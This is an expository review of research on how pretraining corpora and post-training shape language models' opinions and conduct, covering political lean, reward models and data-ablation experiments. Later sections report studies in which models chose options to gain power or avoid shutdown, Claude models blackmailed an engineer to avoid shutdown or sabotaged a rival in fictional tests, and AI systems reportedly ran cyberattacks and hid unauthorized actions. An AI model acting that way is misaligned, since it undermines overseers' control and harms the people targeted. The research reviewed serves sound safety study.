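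Post-training departs furthest from the survey model, because it can leave a source's share of the answers unrelated to its share of the text. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on several sets of solved mathematical problems, each with a recognisable style, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. One model began reinforcement learning with 62 percent of its answers in one style and 28 percent in another, but soon switched almost entirely to the second style, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in pretraining, the model began with a similar split but settled on the first style and became less accurate.

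In that experiment, reinforcement learning selected one pattern from the pretraining text and suppressed the rest, and the selected pattern wasn't always the most common one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view of reasoning models that fits this result: reinforcement learning mostly increases the frequency of behaviour the base model could already produce. Opinions may work differently, since there is no answer key for views on apprenticeships. Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training selects and refines one character, the assistant. If so, a chatbot's default opinion is closer to what that character would say than to the average opinion of everyone who posted.

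No formula yet connects the bias in a corpus to the bias in a model trained on it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) assumes in its proofs that training data are a random sample of the target population. It acknowledges that real corpora are convenience samples with complex selection biases, and leaves the mathematics of that case to future work. Researchers can instead compare a model's answers directly with people's. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) does this by estimating how many real respondents a model's simulated answers can stand in for, a counterpart to Meng's effective sample size. The estimate falls as the distribution of simulated answers moves away from the human one.

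## Whose opinions language models express

If a researcher asks a chatbot thirty times whether a sixteen-year-old should leave school for an apprenticeship, and it answers yes twenty times and no ten times, researchers call this split the model's opinion. The term leaves open whether the model believes what it writes. Researchers can compare the split with a poll of parents or with the balance of views in the text the model learned from.

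### From a survey question to a score

Researchers usually start with a survey that people have already answered. To get a model's answers in the same form, they can ask each question many times and count the replies, ask once and read the probability the model gives to each option, or ask the model to state percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often the last two methods disagree about the most likely answer.

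The next step is to measure how far apart the two sets of answers are. For questions with ordered options, a common score is

alignment = 1 − average of W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and the average runs over all the questions. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to make the two sets match, multiplied by the number of steps they move. Say 40 percent of parents approve of leaving school, 20 percent have no view and 40 percent disapprove. If the model's answers split 70, 20 and 10, then 30 percent of them have to move two steps, so W is 0.6 and the alignment is 0.7. If they split 40, 50 and 10, the same 30 percent move only one step, and the alignment is 0.85.

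Other researchers use a correlation across questions, which can be high even when a model's level of support differs from the public's. If public support for three policies is 40, 50 and 60 percent, and a model supports them in 70, 80 and 90 percent of its answers, the correlation is 1 even though the model is 30 points too favourable on each policy. The main studies that compare models with their training text report correlations, which show whether a model's answers rise and fall with the text from one issue to the next but give little evidence of whether the levels match.

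Both measures can miss which opinions tend to occur together. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small model answer like ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, using either a prompt instruction or further training on posts from Reddit communities such as r/AskAGerman. The further training generally brought the answers to single questions closer to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. But the pattern of which answers tended to go together across the ten groups correlated with the human pattern at only 0.09 after further training and 0.16 with prompting, while two random halves of the human sample matched almost perfectly.

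### Which people the answers resemble

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues set the pattern for this work in 2023 with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built a test called OpinionQA from Pew's American polls and found that the models' answers differed from those of US groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not close the gap. People aged 65 and over and widowed people were among the worst represented. A shortage of older people's writing might be the reason, since the heaviest tweeters in Pew's data were young, but a comparison with survey answers can't identify a cause. As Williams and colleagues note, Santurkar's team also found that OpenAI's post-trained models were a closer match for people who resembled the company's human raters than for other people, which suggests a source of bias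 unrelated to the web.

Many later tests have found that chatbots lean left, at least by American standards. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly to the right, but its scores varied too much for that lean to be statistically significant. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models writing freely on debated issues also leaned left, taking positions close to those of US Democrats.

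How far left the models lean is less certain. According to the review of earlier work in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), the first tests exaggerated the lean, and small changes in the format of a question can shift a model's position substantially. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a left-libertarian tendency mainly in larger models that reliably respond to what a statement says. A model that picks options by their position on the page also scores near the centre, so a central score may not reflect balanced views.

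### Why the answers change

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, tested nine models on 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Most of the models favoured posts by US Democrats over posts by Republicans. For each post, they asked five multiple-choice questions about the model's stance, then had the model write a reply to the politician and a comment quoting the post. They checked consistency closely for one model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, on 2,000 cases. At least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed in 1,460 cases. The reply and the comment also matched the majority answer in only 714 cases, about 36 percent of the 2,000.

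Osman and colleagues read 30 of the disagreements, each with three responses, to see what had gone wrong. Of the 90 responses, 22 expressed only weak agreement or disagreement, ten missed the post's main point, nine cited a lack of context and five were refusals. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from hedging and misreading rather than switching sides.

Post-training makes models hedge more. The post-trained version of Gemma gave neutral answers 22 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for its base model, and Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen changed in the same direction. Among answers that were neither neutral nor unsure, the post-trained versions were at least as consistent as the base models. A chatbot that takes sides less often may therefore still be consistent about which side it takes.

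The task surrounding a question can affect a model's answer more than the question's wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on matters such as which has the more interesting culture. They posed the same choice on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For one version of Llama, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for rephrasing the question and 5 percent for changing the randomness of the model's output.

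All five models ranked rich northern countries higher when no job was specified than they did on average, so that condition was not a neutral baseline either. But when Trhlik and colleagues had the models rank 50 outcomes, from receiving a dollar to nuclear war, the broad order hardly changed between jobs.

A plausible explanation, which Trhlik and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that each task brings out what the model learned from similar writing in pretraining. If that is right, the loss of forum text would show up most clearly when someone asks for forum-like advice, and a researcher who asked the model only survey questions could miss it.

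### Opinions inside reward models

During post-training, a reward model often stands in for human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers, so its opinions can spread to the chatbot. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, worked out those opinions by having seven reward models score every option of a survey question. If r is the score of an option, its share of the reward model's opinion is

exp(r) / Σ exp(r),

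where the sum runs over all the options. Two options with scores of 1 and 0 get 73 and 27 percent.

Alignment with people's opinions depended mostly on the choice of reward model. On one dataset, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the seven reward models ranked demographic groups in a similar order. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is surprising given that chatbots lean left.

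This may have little to do with what those people think. Doubling both scores in the example, to 2 and 0, changes the shares to 88 and 12 percent without changing which answer scores highest. A reward model that gave all its options similar scores would produce an even spread of answers, so it would match whichever group was most evenly divided, whatever that group believed. Elle's ranking of groups could partly reflect this, which makes it weaker evidence of political sympathy than it looks.

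In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Llama did the same for words about individual achievement and freedom. The same difference appeared in the pretrained base models, and in reward models that the researchers trained on both using identical human preferences.

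So even when a developer collects fresh human judgments, the reward model already carries something over from pretraining. Christian and colleagues can't say which text was responsible, because Gemma and Llama differ in design and training method as well as in their corpora, and neither company has published its corpus.

### Supreme Court cases

To connect a model's opinions with its training text, researchers need models whose training data they can search. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compares the opinions of eight models with those in five public corpora and in a poll on 32 US Supreme Court cases. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each poll question. In a case on whether states could ban religious gatherings during the pandemic, 54 percent of respondents sided with the court, including 77 percent of Republicans and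 29 percent of Democrats.

The researchers asked each model about each case in six wordings, five times per wording, for a total of 30 answers per case. To measure a corpus's leaning, they searched it for keywords. For a case on lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma, the corpus used to train the early OLMo models. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters then rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the average into a probability.

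The two OLMo models' answers correlated with the leaning of the Dolma corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. The higher figure means that the corpus's leaning accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in that model's answers from case to case. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with public opinion. A further test confirmed that the answers of both OLMo models and GPT-4o matched three of the corpora more closely than they matched the people surveyed.

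The results for the other models are less clear. The larger version of Llama 3 correlated at 0.53 with a corpus resembling its training data and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public. BLOOMZ, which was trained on many languages, did not correlate significantly with the corpora the researchers linked to it.

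Only the OLMo models were trained on exactly the corpus that Xu and colleagues searched. For the others, the researchers used the closest public substitute or had no information about the training data. Yet six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, correlated significantly with each of Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. These corpora apparently contain a similar balance of opinion on the 32 cases, so a high correlation with one doesn't prove that a model's views came from it.

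The method also risks circularity, because the Llama model that rated the documents was one of the eight models tested. If it tends to rate ambiguous documents as supporting the side its own answers favour, the corpus will appear to match the models more closely than it does. On 80 documents that people also rated, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.68, which is decent agreement but leaves room for this error. The result may not hold for casual talk about the same subjects, because a search for the names of court cases mostly finds text that discusses the law.

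### Left and right in six corpora

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues took random samples from the corpora instead of searching for keywords. They left out code, mathematics and text in other languages, then had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones.

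| Corpus | Use | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

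Post-training data contains less politics than pretraining data, but the politics it does contain is much more one-sided.

Ceron and colleagues then compared text and models on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and the environment. For a corpus, the stance on an issue is

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. Eighty supporters and twenty opponents give 0.6. For the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. To keep the wording from deciding the result, they put each statement in six forms with twelve different instructions and took 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement.

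The average correlation between the text's stance and the model's was 0.88. Most base models already showed the link. The correlation was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model and its main pretraining corpus, and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many unusable answers. Post-training raised Olmo 3's correlation only slightly, to between 0.93 and 0.96. Xu and colleagues had also looked for a link with post-training data and found none. The two teams' methods differ too much to show why.

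The average correlation of 0.88 is less secure than it sounds. It combines seven model-corpus pairs, but five of them use Olmo 3 at different stages, so only three model families are included. Each correlation is also based on just eight points, and the plausible range for Falcon 2 is 0.46 to 0.98.

The classifier also makes errors. In a test on news articles, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents could be higher. Errors on neutral documents could distort the ratios in either direction. About 60 percent of the test articles had a political leaning, but only 6 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 do, so errors on neutral documents matter more there. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 percent of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, these would make up about a quarter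 of all the documents it labelled left-leaning. However, a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also found more left-leaning than right-leaning news in the three corpora where the researchers could make one.

Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish a cause. One reason for caution is that the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably have matched The Pile nearly as well as it matched RefinedWeb. Any source that favours welfare and environmental protection and opposes strict migration policy would do well on this test. To show that text changes a model's opinions, researchers have to alter the training text and retrain the model.

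### What this implies for lost conversation

The leftward lean of training text predates most of the recent retreat from public posting, so the move to group chats can't explain it. The Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT and before websites began to refuse AI crawlers, and its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is higher than that of Dolma 3. The two corpora also differ in their sources and filters, so this comparison doesn't show that the lean is shrinking.

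Modest changes in who posts would probably not move the overall balance much. If Dolma 3 lost a tenth of its left-leaning documents and nothing else, its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall from 1.8 to 1.6. It would have to lose 44 percent of its left-leaning documents to reach an even balance. One-sided losses that large do happen on single platforms. By a rough estimate from Törnberg's survey, Democrats' political posts on X fell by about 73 percent in four years. A whole corpus would shift that far only if the same thing happened across thousands of unrelated websites.

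The similarity between corpora built from different sources and with different filters supports this less than it seems to, because all of the pretraining corpora draw at least partly on Common Crawl. They share its gaps, and a change in what Common Crawl can reach would affect every new corpus made from it. The corpora also agree more on the direction of their stances than on the strength. On economic policy, The Pile and RefinedWeb lean roughly twice as strongly as the two Olmo 3 corpora.

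Eight broad issues also give only a coarse measure of what a corpus has lost. A crawl could lose every thread in which parents discuss apprenticeships without changing its average stance on welfare or migration. A model trained on it would appear politically unchanged but would contain less information about what such parents say to one another.

These results may seem to conflict with the growth of partisan sources in FineWeb, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reported in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, because the two teams classified different things. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti labelled whole websites by the politics of the people who shared them, while Ceron and colleagues labelled single documents by their content. A university's web page can therefore count as partisan by the first method and neutral by the second, and the reverse can happen with an angry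 opinion column in a newspaper with a mixed readership. This helps explain why partisan text looks so much more common in FineWeb than in Ceron and colleagues' pretraining corpora, where only about 5 percent of documents had a political leaning.

The share of partisan text can also grow without changing the ratio of left to right. If a corpus went from four left-leaning and two right-leaning documents in every hundred to six and three, it would contain 50% more partisan text, but the ratio would still be two to one. Running Ceron and colleagues' classifier on each year's FineWeb release would show whether this kind of growth has happened.

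## Whether pretraining text changes how a finished model behaves

Several teams have changed the training text and compared how the resulting models behave. This is a more direct test than correlating a corpus with a model's opinions, which can't show how much lost conversation matters. The teams found that fairly small amounts of text can change what a model does and that some of these changes survive post-training. But the text they changed was about AI, or came from viral posts and an abusive message board. No experiment described here removed private-style conversation from a corpus.

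### Text about AI behaving well or badly

Many stories and articles on the web describe AI systems that deceive or harm people. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team used word lists to remove most documents about AI, about 9 percent of the total, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the data. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction, each describing an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in the third model's documents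 and badly in the fourth's.

The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a safe option and a harmful one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or reach some similar goal. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
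| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 percent is the paper's best-known result, but the last column is more convincing. For each question in the middle column, the team had generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the safe choice in a similar situation, so the model had in effect been trained on the answers. The questions in the last column had no such documents, yet the model improved just as much on them.

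A model that picked at random would make the harmful choice half the time. The 45 percent rate for ordinary web text is close to that, so it may partly reflect a model that hadn't learned a consistent pattern for how an AI assistant would act. The documents about bad behaviour had little effect, and none on the questions they didn't cover.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples made the harmful choice 9 percent of the time and the model with ordinary text 34 percent. The gap was still 25 points, down from 36 before post-training. The safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned users' harmful requests, not an AI's own misconduct, and the post-training didn't include the kind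 of reinforcement learning that large companies now use. A developer who trained directly against the tested behaviour might close more of the gap.

So 1 percent of a corpus can change a finished model's behaviour if all of it is about that behaviour. Lost forum threads, however, cover thousands of subjects and are far less repetitive than the synthetic documents. The model trained without text about AI is a closer parallel to losing conversation from a corpus, because the team removed text that was already on the web. Its share of harmful choices fell by 14 to 18 points. Removing what people write about a subject can evidently change a model's behaviour on that subject, sometimes for the better.

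### Whether the text has to come early

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of the base model's training. This used about a tenth as much synthetic text and worked almost as well. After post-training, the model made harmful choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such examples throughout.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had a language model write short first-person comments judging the content of about 10 percent of the documents in a corpus by a written set of values. The comments added only 0.55 percent to the training text. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining, and another only during midtraining, the final stretch of pretraining. Both then had identical post-training on 300,000 conversations written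 to express the same values.

In models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, early comments worked much better than late ones on moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. The model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the model with late comments put learning and creativity first, as did models trained without comments. Late comments were enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safety training.

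Differences between the two teams' tests may explain part of their disagreement. Tice and colleagues' late documents described the same sort of dilemma as their questions, so a model could apply them fairly directly. Minder and colleagues' comments were about web pages, so the model had to apply the values to a different kind of situation, and early exposure may matter more for that. Minder and colleagues also report that the advantage of early exposure grows with scale, since the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points for a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. That trend is based on only two models, which differed in both size and amount of training.

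The benefit also depended on post-training. Much of it disappeared when Minder and colleagues used example conversations that didn't match the character in the comments. Pretraining seems to have taught the model a character, but post-training still had to get the assistant to act like it.

Pretraining text also appears to affect how well a learned behaviour lasts. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models that learned to comment on the safety of text during post-training alone with models that also learned it during pretraining. Further training on other material quickly erased the habit in the first group but not in the second. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that otherwise matched models, taught to refuse harmful requests in the same way, lost that behaviour at different rates depending on the last text they had seen in pretraining. Two models can therefore behave alike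 at release and diverge after a customer trains them further.

### Viral posts as training text

Language models might be better off if people stopped posting on social media. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took a million public Twitter posts and labelled as "junk" those with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. For comparison, they used posts of more than 100 tokens that nobody had liked or shared. They trained four existing chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens of either the junk or the comparison posts, then on 5,000 example answers to restore normal chat behaviour. The table shows the results for the largest model, a version of Llama 3.

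| Test (0 to 100) | No posts | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of obeying harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy, on a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

Most of the wrong answers on the science questions came from models that skipped some or all of the reasoning. The psychopathy scores are the least reliable figures in the table. Long posts that nobody liked also raised the score from 2 to 40, and a half-and-half mixture gave 29, lower than either kind of post alone would predict.

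Training on 50,000 more example answers, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, repaired only part of the damage. On the science questions, the model went from 20 points below its original score to 17.3 points below.

These results are weak evidence about a normal corpus. Xing and colleagues trained finished models on the posts, so the posts were nearly the last thing the models learned from. Ordinary pretraining mixes such posts with trillions of other tokens, and months of further work on the model follow. The effect also depended on the share of junk. When junk made up a fifth of the added posts instead of all of them, scores on science, long texts and harmful requests were within a point of those for models trained only on long posts.

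The experiment points to a possible problem with private messages, which are mostly short. Xing and colleagues tested the two features of junk separately. Training on short posts, chosen without regard to popularity, lowered the science score by 10 points compared with training on long ones. Training on popular posts, chosen without regard to length, lowered it by 16.6 points compared with training on ignored ones. A WhatsApp log has no viral posts but many one-line messages. If a developer could add such logs in bulk at the end of training, the model might learn to answer in fragments. The effect might well be smaller than in this test, though, because the test used isolated posts and the messages in a chat are connected.

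### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Some of the talk that leaves the public web is cruel or prejudiced, and many developers filter such text out anyway. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a reason to keep some of it. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text and added 4chan posts in steps from 0 to 25 percent. They trained two models at each step to reduce the influence of chance, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

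The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text the models wrote in response to prompts about minorities and other groups. Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 |
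| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any correction, the model pretrained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With each kind of correction it was less toxic, though the difference was under 2 points when the correction used example answers. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. Weak steering is the better comparison because it barely worsened the 4chan model's predictions and still left that model less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan made up more than roughly 10 percent of the pretraining data.

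Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It represents each one roughly as a direction in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a direction of length 1 and the maximum runs over all the other concepts j. Suppose the direction for insults lies at 60 degrees to the direction for casual slang. The overlap is then 0.5, so pushing the model one unit away from insults also pushes it half a unit away from slang. A model that has seen many insults can give them a more separate direction, and a developer can then suppress them with fewer side effects. In a tiny test model, entanglement did fall as a rare pattern became more common. For the larger models the evidence is less direct. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity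 detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately if the model had trained on 4chan.

Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, the model given extra documents about AI behaving badly made fewer harmful choices than the model given ordinary web text. They suggest the same explanation, that a model is easier to train out of a bad behaviour it has seen often, but they did not test this.

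Xing and colleagues found that bad text did lasting harm and Li and colleagues found that it helped, but they trained their models in a different order. Li and colleagues mixed the bad text into pretraining and corrected the model afterwards, while Xing and colleagues added it after the model's main correction.

Li and colleagues' result means that a cleaner corpus isn't automatically a safer one. If the bluntest talk moves to closed channels, developers may find it harder to teach a model to recognise and avoid cruelty. But the result comes from 4chan, which is public and anonymous, and abuse is only one kind of frank talk. Nobody has tested whether a model also needs to see many people admit to regret, shame or doubt to respond well to such admissions.

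### When later training decides

Post-training can also override any opinions a base model expressed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

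Training on example answers changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. One Llama model trained on WildChat, which contains real people's conversations with a chatbot, became 38 points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, mostly in the first tenth of the training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. These changes matched the datasets, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from the chatbot that wrote its answers, so even a dataset of real human conversations can mainly pass on an older model's opinions.

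The next stage, training on preference pairs, usually changed the model's stances much less. In two standard datasets, the better and worse answers in a pair mostly took the same side and differed in style. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting shifts as minimal, which understates some of them. On climate change, two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points. When the team built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one common method strengthened a stance the model already leaned towards but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite stance. Another, which penalises a model for departing from its starting point, left the stance almost unchanged.

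These results are good evidence that example answers can outweigh a much larger pretraining corpus when someone asks a chatbot directly for its view. They don't show that pretraining has no influence, because Bhatia and colleagues never varied the pretraining text and left its role to future work. The results are also compatible with the strong correlations other researchers found between corpora and opinions, because a model can become more neutral on every subject and still rank policies in the same order as its corpus.

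Similar evidence comes from much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and trained them on example answers alone. They found that these models scored much like the released versions on safety tests, even though the released versions had also had reinforcement learning. The researchers credit pretraining and example answers together, but the comparison can't separate their effects because both versions had the same pretraining. They also warn against assuming that other companies' models work the same way.

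*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, reports that trying to remove an unwanted trait by deleting the example answers that show it often works surprisingly badly. Deletion should work if example answers cause the trait. The filter may be missing examples that carry the trait less obviously, or the trait may come partly from elsewhere, possibly from pretraining.

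### What happens where later training has gaps

Anthropic's work on its Claude models shows how much later training can do and what its limits are. In tests using fictional scenarios, some earlier Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival system. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to prevent this.

The team first tried the obvious approach of training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Thirty million tokens of these examples reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with 85 million tokens to about 1 percent. The team then matched that result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives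 advice. This model also did better on a broader set of safety tests than the models trained on the earlier examples.

Good post-training can thus do much to fix the problem. But Kutasov and colleagues think the problem arose because Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their view, when a test put the model in an unfamiliar situation, with tools to use and nobody to talk to, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

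To change those expectations, the team trained base models on stories about admirable AIs and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, yet in the best case this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning. As in Tice and colleagues' late-insertion test, text resembling pretraining material changed a finished model's behaviour, although the text came at the end of pretraining.

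Kutasov and colleagues present these methods as a way to make training generalize, but AI systems have continued to misbehave. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Those incidents may have several causes, so they don't prove that alignment training generalizes poorly. Kutasov and colleagues also report more direct evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

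If post-training works best in situations similar to its examples, pretraining text should matter most in situations unlike them. Developers expect direct questions about immigration, so the examples cover them well. The examples are less likely to cover a user who pastes in a tense family group chat and asks what her sister really meant. To answer her, a model would have to draw on whatever it learned in pretraining about how relatives talk to one another. This is an inference from tests of AI misconduct, and no researcher cited here has tested it on conversation.

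### The missing experiment

To find out how losing conversation affects a model, researchers would have to remove conversation from the training data and measure how the model deals with people. The closest experiments have not done both. Fan and colleagues removed websites that refuse crawlers but measured factual knowledge, while Tice and colleagues measured conduct after removing text about AI.

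Open corpora contain very little real private conversation, so researchers would struggle to test its effect by removing it. They could instead add donated group chats to one of two otherwise identical corpora, or remove the closest public substitute, such as threads in which anonymous people ask for personal advice. Donated chats would be more realistic, but they would come only from groups in which everyone agreed to share them. Public threads are easier to get, but a model trained without them might perform well and still lack something found only in private conversation.

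The removed text also needs a replacement, or the model will train on less text overall as well as less conversation. If the replacements were articles on other subjects, any difference might come from the change of subject. A better replacement for forty replies about apprenticeships would be articles about apprenticeships with the same number of tokens.

How the team chose what to remove would matter as much as the amount, because removing the same share of each side of an argument leaves the balance of opinion unchanged. The experiment would therefore need four corpora: one complete, one with no conversation, one missing half its conversation at random, and one missing the same amount from particular people, such as those who write least or withdraw when a discussion turns hostile.

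Each corpus would need several training runs, because two models trained on the same text with different random starting points also differ somewhat. One of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, so three runs for each of four corpora would take about 240,000. Models the size of Li and colleagues' need at most about 190 processor-hours each, or around 2,300 for all twelve runs. But Minder and colleagues saw a difference of only 4 points in their smaller model and 19 in the larger one, so an experiment on small models could miss an effect that matters in a commercial model.

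Finally, the researchers would have to test every model before and after the same post-training, which should include reinforcement learning. Ideally, they would try a light and a heavy version. An effect that disappeared under the heavy version would matter to people who use base models but hardly at all to chatbot users.

### Three possible harms

People who worry about the loss of conversation often run together three different harms, and a model could suffer one without the others.

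The model's default opinions could be skewed. If supporters of apprenticeships keep posting and opponents stop, a chatbot might recommend apprenticeships too readily. The experiment could measure this with the usual survey questions. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that this harm is the easiest to correct, or to hide, because example answers quickly change how a model responds to a direct question. The skew might last longer in tasks where the opinion is only implied, such as writing a scene in which a boy tells his father he wants to leave school.

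A model could also be bad at predicting how people talk in confidence, even if its own opinions were balanced. It might write a parents' group chat in which nobody admits to being frightened, or take a joke between friends for a threat. Researchers could test for this with real private conversations that the models had never seen. If the average loss per word were 0.2 nats higher for a model trained without conversation than for one trained on the full data, the first model would be assigning about 18 percent less probability, on a geometric average, to the words people actually wrote. Researchers could also have the models continue the same chats, then compare how often someone confesses a doubt in the continuations and in the real chats. Post-training seems unlikely to fix this problem, since most of its example answers show how an assistant should write, and few show how a worried parent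 writes. None of the experiments above measured anything similar.

Third, a model may become a worse starting point for alignment training, so that developers need more examples to make it behave well or its good behaviour wears off sooner. The evidence that pretraining matters is strongest here. In a test with an invented dataset, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the make-up of pretraining data also affected how far bad behaviour spread after a model had learned it in one narrow area. On the hardest task, the rate of bad behaviour in other areas rose from about 7 to 15 percent as the share of misaligned examples in pretraining grew from about a third to all of the data, but on the easiest task the rate barely changed.

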